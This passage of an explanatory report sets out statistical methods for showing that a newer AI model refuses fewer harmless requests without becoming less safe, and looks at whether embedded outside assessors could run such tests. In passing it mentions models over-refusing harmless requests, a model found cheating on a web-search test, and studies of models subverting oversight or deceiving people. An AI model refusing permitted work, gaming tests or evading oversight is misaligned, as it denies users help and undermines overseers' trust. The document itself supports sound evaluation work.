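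*Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a rule of the same form for decision-making systems. Under this rule, a method counts as more efficient only if its outcomes are non-inferior and it uses less of at least one resource, such as computing time.

Requiring both conditions makes it harder to pass by luck, so the testers don't have to correct for running two tests. They do have to correct if an improvement in either rate would count, because two equally good models would then have two chances to show a gain by luck. The simplest solution is to name in advance the rate that must improve, but the testers can instead use a wider 97.5% interval for the improvement.

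Suppose that the testers named over-refusal as the rate that should improve, set a margin of 0.2 points for unsafe responses, and ran 25,000 harmless and 25,000 harmful prompts on both models from the curve example. These are the invented results:

| | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 125 (0.50%) | 250 (1.0%) |
| Newer model | 100 (0.40%) | 275 (1.1%) |
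| Prompts only the older model got wrong | 50 | 88 |
| Prompts only the newer model got wrong | 25 | 113 |
| Discordant pairs | 75 (0.30%) | 201 (0.8%) |
| Change, in percentage points | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 95% interval for the change | −0.17 to −0.03 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Upper end must be below | 0 | 0.2 |
| Condition met? | Yes | No |

With n prompts, of which only the older model got b wrong and only the newer model got c wrong, the change and its standard error are

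change = (c − b)/n

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

and the interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For over-refusal, the standard error is 0.035 points, so the fall of 0.10 is clearly larger than chance would explain. For unsafe responses it is 0.057 points, and the interval just crosses the margin. The claim of a Pareto improvement fails, although over-refusal did improve.

The audit could still change this. If people read the 113 responses that the grader failed only for the newer model and found that 15 were safe, with no errors in the opposite direction, the rise in unsafe responses would shrink to 0.04 points, with an upper limit of about 0.15. The newer model would then pass.

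A looser confidence level could do the same. With a 90% interval, which some studies use for non-inferiority, the upper limit would have been 0.19 instead of 0.21. The testers therefore have to fix both the confidence level and the margin in advance.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

The interval of −0.01 to 0.21 includes zero, so a developer could truthfully report no significant difference in unsafe responses between the two models, even though the interval also includes an increase as large as 0.21.

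An ordinary significance test assumes the models are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. They rarely do when the sample is small. With 1,000 harmful prompts and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.45 to 0.65 percentage points, so the difference would be far from significant even though the unsafe rate might have risen by more than half.

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test, in which the null hypothesis is that the candidate model is unacceptably worse. The data must reject that hypothesis for the candidate to pass, so a small sample makes passing less likely.

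*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models twin problems, one flawed and one valid, and compared two prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of 20 valid problems under either prompt. The p-value is 1, the highest possible, but this doesn't establish that the two error rates are equal, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +16 points.

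The reverse can happen in a very large test. With 100,000 harmful prompts and the same percentages, the interval for the increase in unsafe responses would be about 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points. The newer model would be worse by a statistically significant amount and would still pass. Calling this a "Pareto improvement" would overstate the result, and the report should say that safety fell by an amount the testers had agreed to tolerate.

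### How many prompts it takes

Testing both models on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because prompts that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the other. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. In the example, the newer model also refused 75 of the 125 harmless prompts that the older model refused. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 25,000 prompts, the interval for over-refusal would have been −0.22 to 0.02, which includes zero, so the improvement would not have counted.

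For paired prompts, the number needed for an 80% chance of success is approximately

n = 7.84 × ψ / δ²

where ψ is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the distance between the true change and the limit it has to stay below.

| What the test has to show | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Over-refusal fell (true change 0.5% to 0.4%), different prompts for each model | about 70,000 per model |
| The same, with shared prompts and 0.30% discordant | about 24,000 |
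| Unsafe responses rose by less than 0.2 points, if the models are truly equal and 0.8% of pairs are discordant | about 16,000 |
| The same, if the newer model is truly 0.1 points worse | about 63,000 |
| Unsafe responses rose by less than 0.1 points, if the models are truly equal | about 63,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. With 25,000 prompts per axis, a newer model that was exactly as safe as the older one and actually refused 0.1 points fewer harmless requests would pass both conditions about 78% of the time. A model that was actually 0.1 points less safe would meet the safety condition only 42% of the time, so the failure in the example is unsurprising.

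When a test is too small to establish equivalence, it is sensible not to claim it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested for equivalence within a margin of 2 points on 1,037 practice questions, but did not claim equivalence on the official exam, which had only 77 questions.

Pairing requires a record of what each model did on each prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes for 5,000 items in each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not run paired tests and called its claim of equivalence only suggestive. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can help plan paired comparisons, including when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

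### Translations and paraphrases

These numbers are valid only if every prompt is a separate piece of evidence. A request in ten languages tests the same idea ten times, so a model that refuses the English version will often refuse several of the others. Statisticians call such a group of prompts a cluster.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on MGSM, a test with 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error that allowed for clustering was 1.88 times the one that treated all 2,500 questions as independent. The effective sample size is divided by the square of that ratio, so the 2,500 questions gave as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

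If the 25,000 harmless prompts in the example were 2,500 requests in ten languages with the same ratio, the interval for over-refusal would widen to [−0.23, 0.03], and the newer model would fail on that condition too. The testers would need about 83,000 prompts instead of 24,000. Refusals may cluster more or less than mathematics answers do, and the testers could only find out from the data.

Paraphrases of a question and repeated runs of a scenario are also not independent observations. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and used the question as the unit of analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs on ODCV-Bench. The upper limit on its violation rate would be 4.5% if all the runs were independent, but Li and colleagues counted the 40 scenarios instead and got 8.8%.

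Translations are still worth including because a model can improve in English and get worse in Korean. But translating a request doesn't widen the range of requests tested, so the report should give the number of distinct requests alongside the number of prompts.

### Results for each category

An overall rate can hide a decline in one category. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that the combined score didn't change even though two had clearly shifted.

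Requiring the newer model to pass on every topic takes many more prompts, though. If the 25,000 harmful prompts cover 15 topics equally, each topic has about 1,670. Even with no measured difference, the interval for each topic would be about ±0.43 points, so the newer model could not meet a margin of 0.2 on any topic. Meeting it on all 15 would take at least 235,000 prompts.

A workable compromise is to apply the strict margin to the overall rate, with fixed weights, and a looser margin to each topic. With a margin of 1 point per topic and the same share of discordant pairs, two equally safe models would pass on all 15 topics about 93% of the time. For the most dangerous topics, testers can collect more prompts and set a tighter margin.

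Claims of improvement in single topics need a correction for multiple comparisons, because a topic can seem to improve by chance. Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies it to every comparison, including those the user might not want to report. A surprising result is better treated as a hypothesis to test with new data. After the preliminary run, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two kinds of behaviour that had shifted and reported only the results from the new questions.

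The testers should commit to publishing, whatever the outcome, the four counts for each topic (both models right, both wrong, and each model wrong alone), the intervals, and any departure from the plan. Later corrections must cover both models. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on a web-search test because a better detector had found three more cases of cheating. It re-checked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, which is reasonable for correcting one model's published score but would bias a comparison between models.

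### Costs and objections

Writing the prompts would probably cost the most. If a matched pair takes 15 minutes to write and check, 25,000 pairs take 6,250 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work. Language models can draft them much faster, as they did for the 140,000 prompts in Anthropic's harder set, but people still have to check the labels, and drafts from one model may be similar enough to form clusters. A developer could reasonably argue that the money would be better spent on finding and fixing failures. The full design makes sense for a claim that buyers or regulators will rely on, but a smaller one is enough to catch a large regression before release.

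Retired models are harder to test, but a developer could keep each one available to testers for a year or two after withdrawing it. Otherwise, the holder of the sealed prompts could run them on every model at release and store the responses, then have one grader score the old and new responses together. This works for a model without outside safeguards, because its weights don't change after release, but not for a whole product. It would also expose the prompts before the newer model finished training.

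Sealed sets also become less useful over time. The holder can replace part of the set each year and keep the rest as anchor items, but the prompts could leak each time they are reused.

People will disagree about margins, too. A security company and a school have good reasons to tolerate different amounts of harm, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends a smaller margin for anyone for whom a wrong action would be especially harmful. Publishing the interval lets readers apply their own margins. The newer model in the example would pass with any margin above about 0.21 points. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* similarly reported that its verdicts stayed the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

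More seriously, small losses add up. If each of five successive models had an unsafe rate 0.15 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, all five could pass a large enough test with a margin of 0.2 points, even though the rate rose from 1.0% to 1.75% overall. Comparing every new model with one fixed early model as well as its predecessor would reveal the cumulative increase, which is another reason to keep old models available.

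### Could the embedded assessors run it?

Outside assessors have been working inside Anthropic and OpenAI since late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

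Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and a Pareto claim would suit them well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies rarely make structured, standardized claims that anyone could check. But Cotra was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is much less settled than it is for refusals. A developer could write such a claim about refusals in a sentence or two.

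Unlike other outsiders, embedded assessors could also run retired models, test a model with its classifiers switched off, and search the training data for the test prompts, if the developer agreed.

However, the plans published so far concern other risks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI to study whether models try to subvert human oversight, and none of its four areas covers refusals. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They may also run some of their own evaluations on the available models, which would allow a small comparison of refusals, but six weeks is short for the full comparison.

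The terms of access are another obstacle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot with Transluce appears much more restrictive. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't publish a comparison that includes a new model until OpenAI releases that model.

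Developers can also remove evidence from the assessors' reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. Refusal counts reveal far less about how a company builds its models, so a developer would have less reason to redact them, but the agreement should still guarantee, before the test begins, that they will be published.

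It may be best to split the work. An independent group would hold the prompts and test released products through ordinary accounts, while the embedded assessors would handle the older models and the tests without safeguards. SecureBio is closest to being able to do the independent group's part, since it already measures both rates on a regular schedule and works with Anthropic. But its test covers only biology, and its 542 prompts are far too few to detect a change of a tenth of a point.
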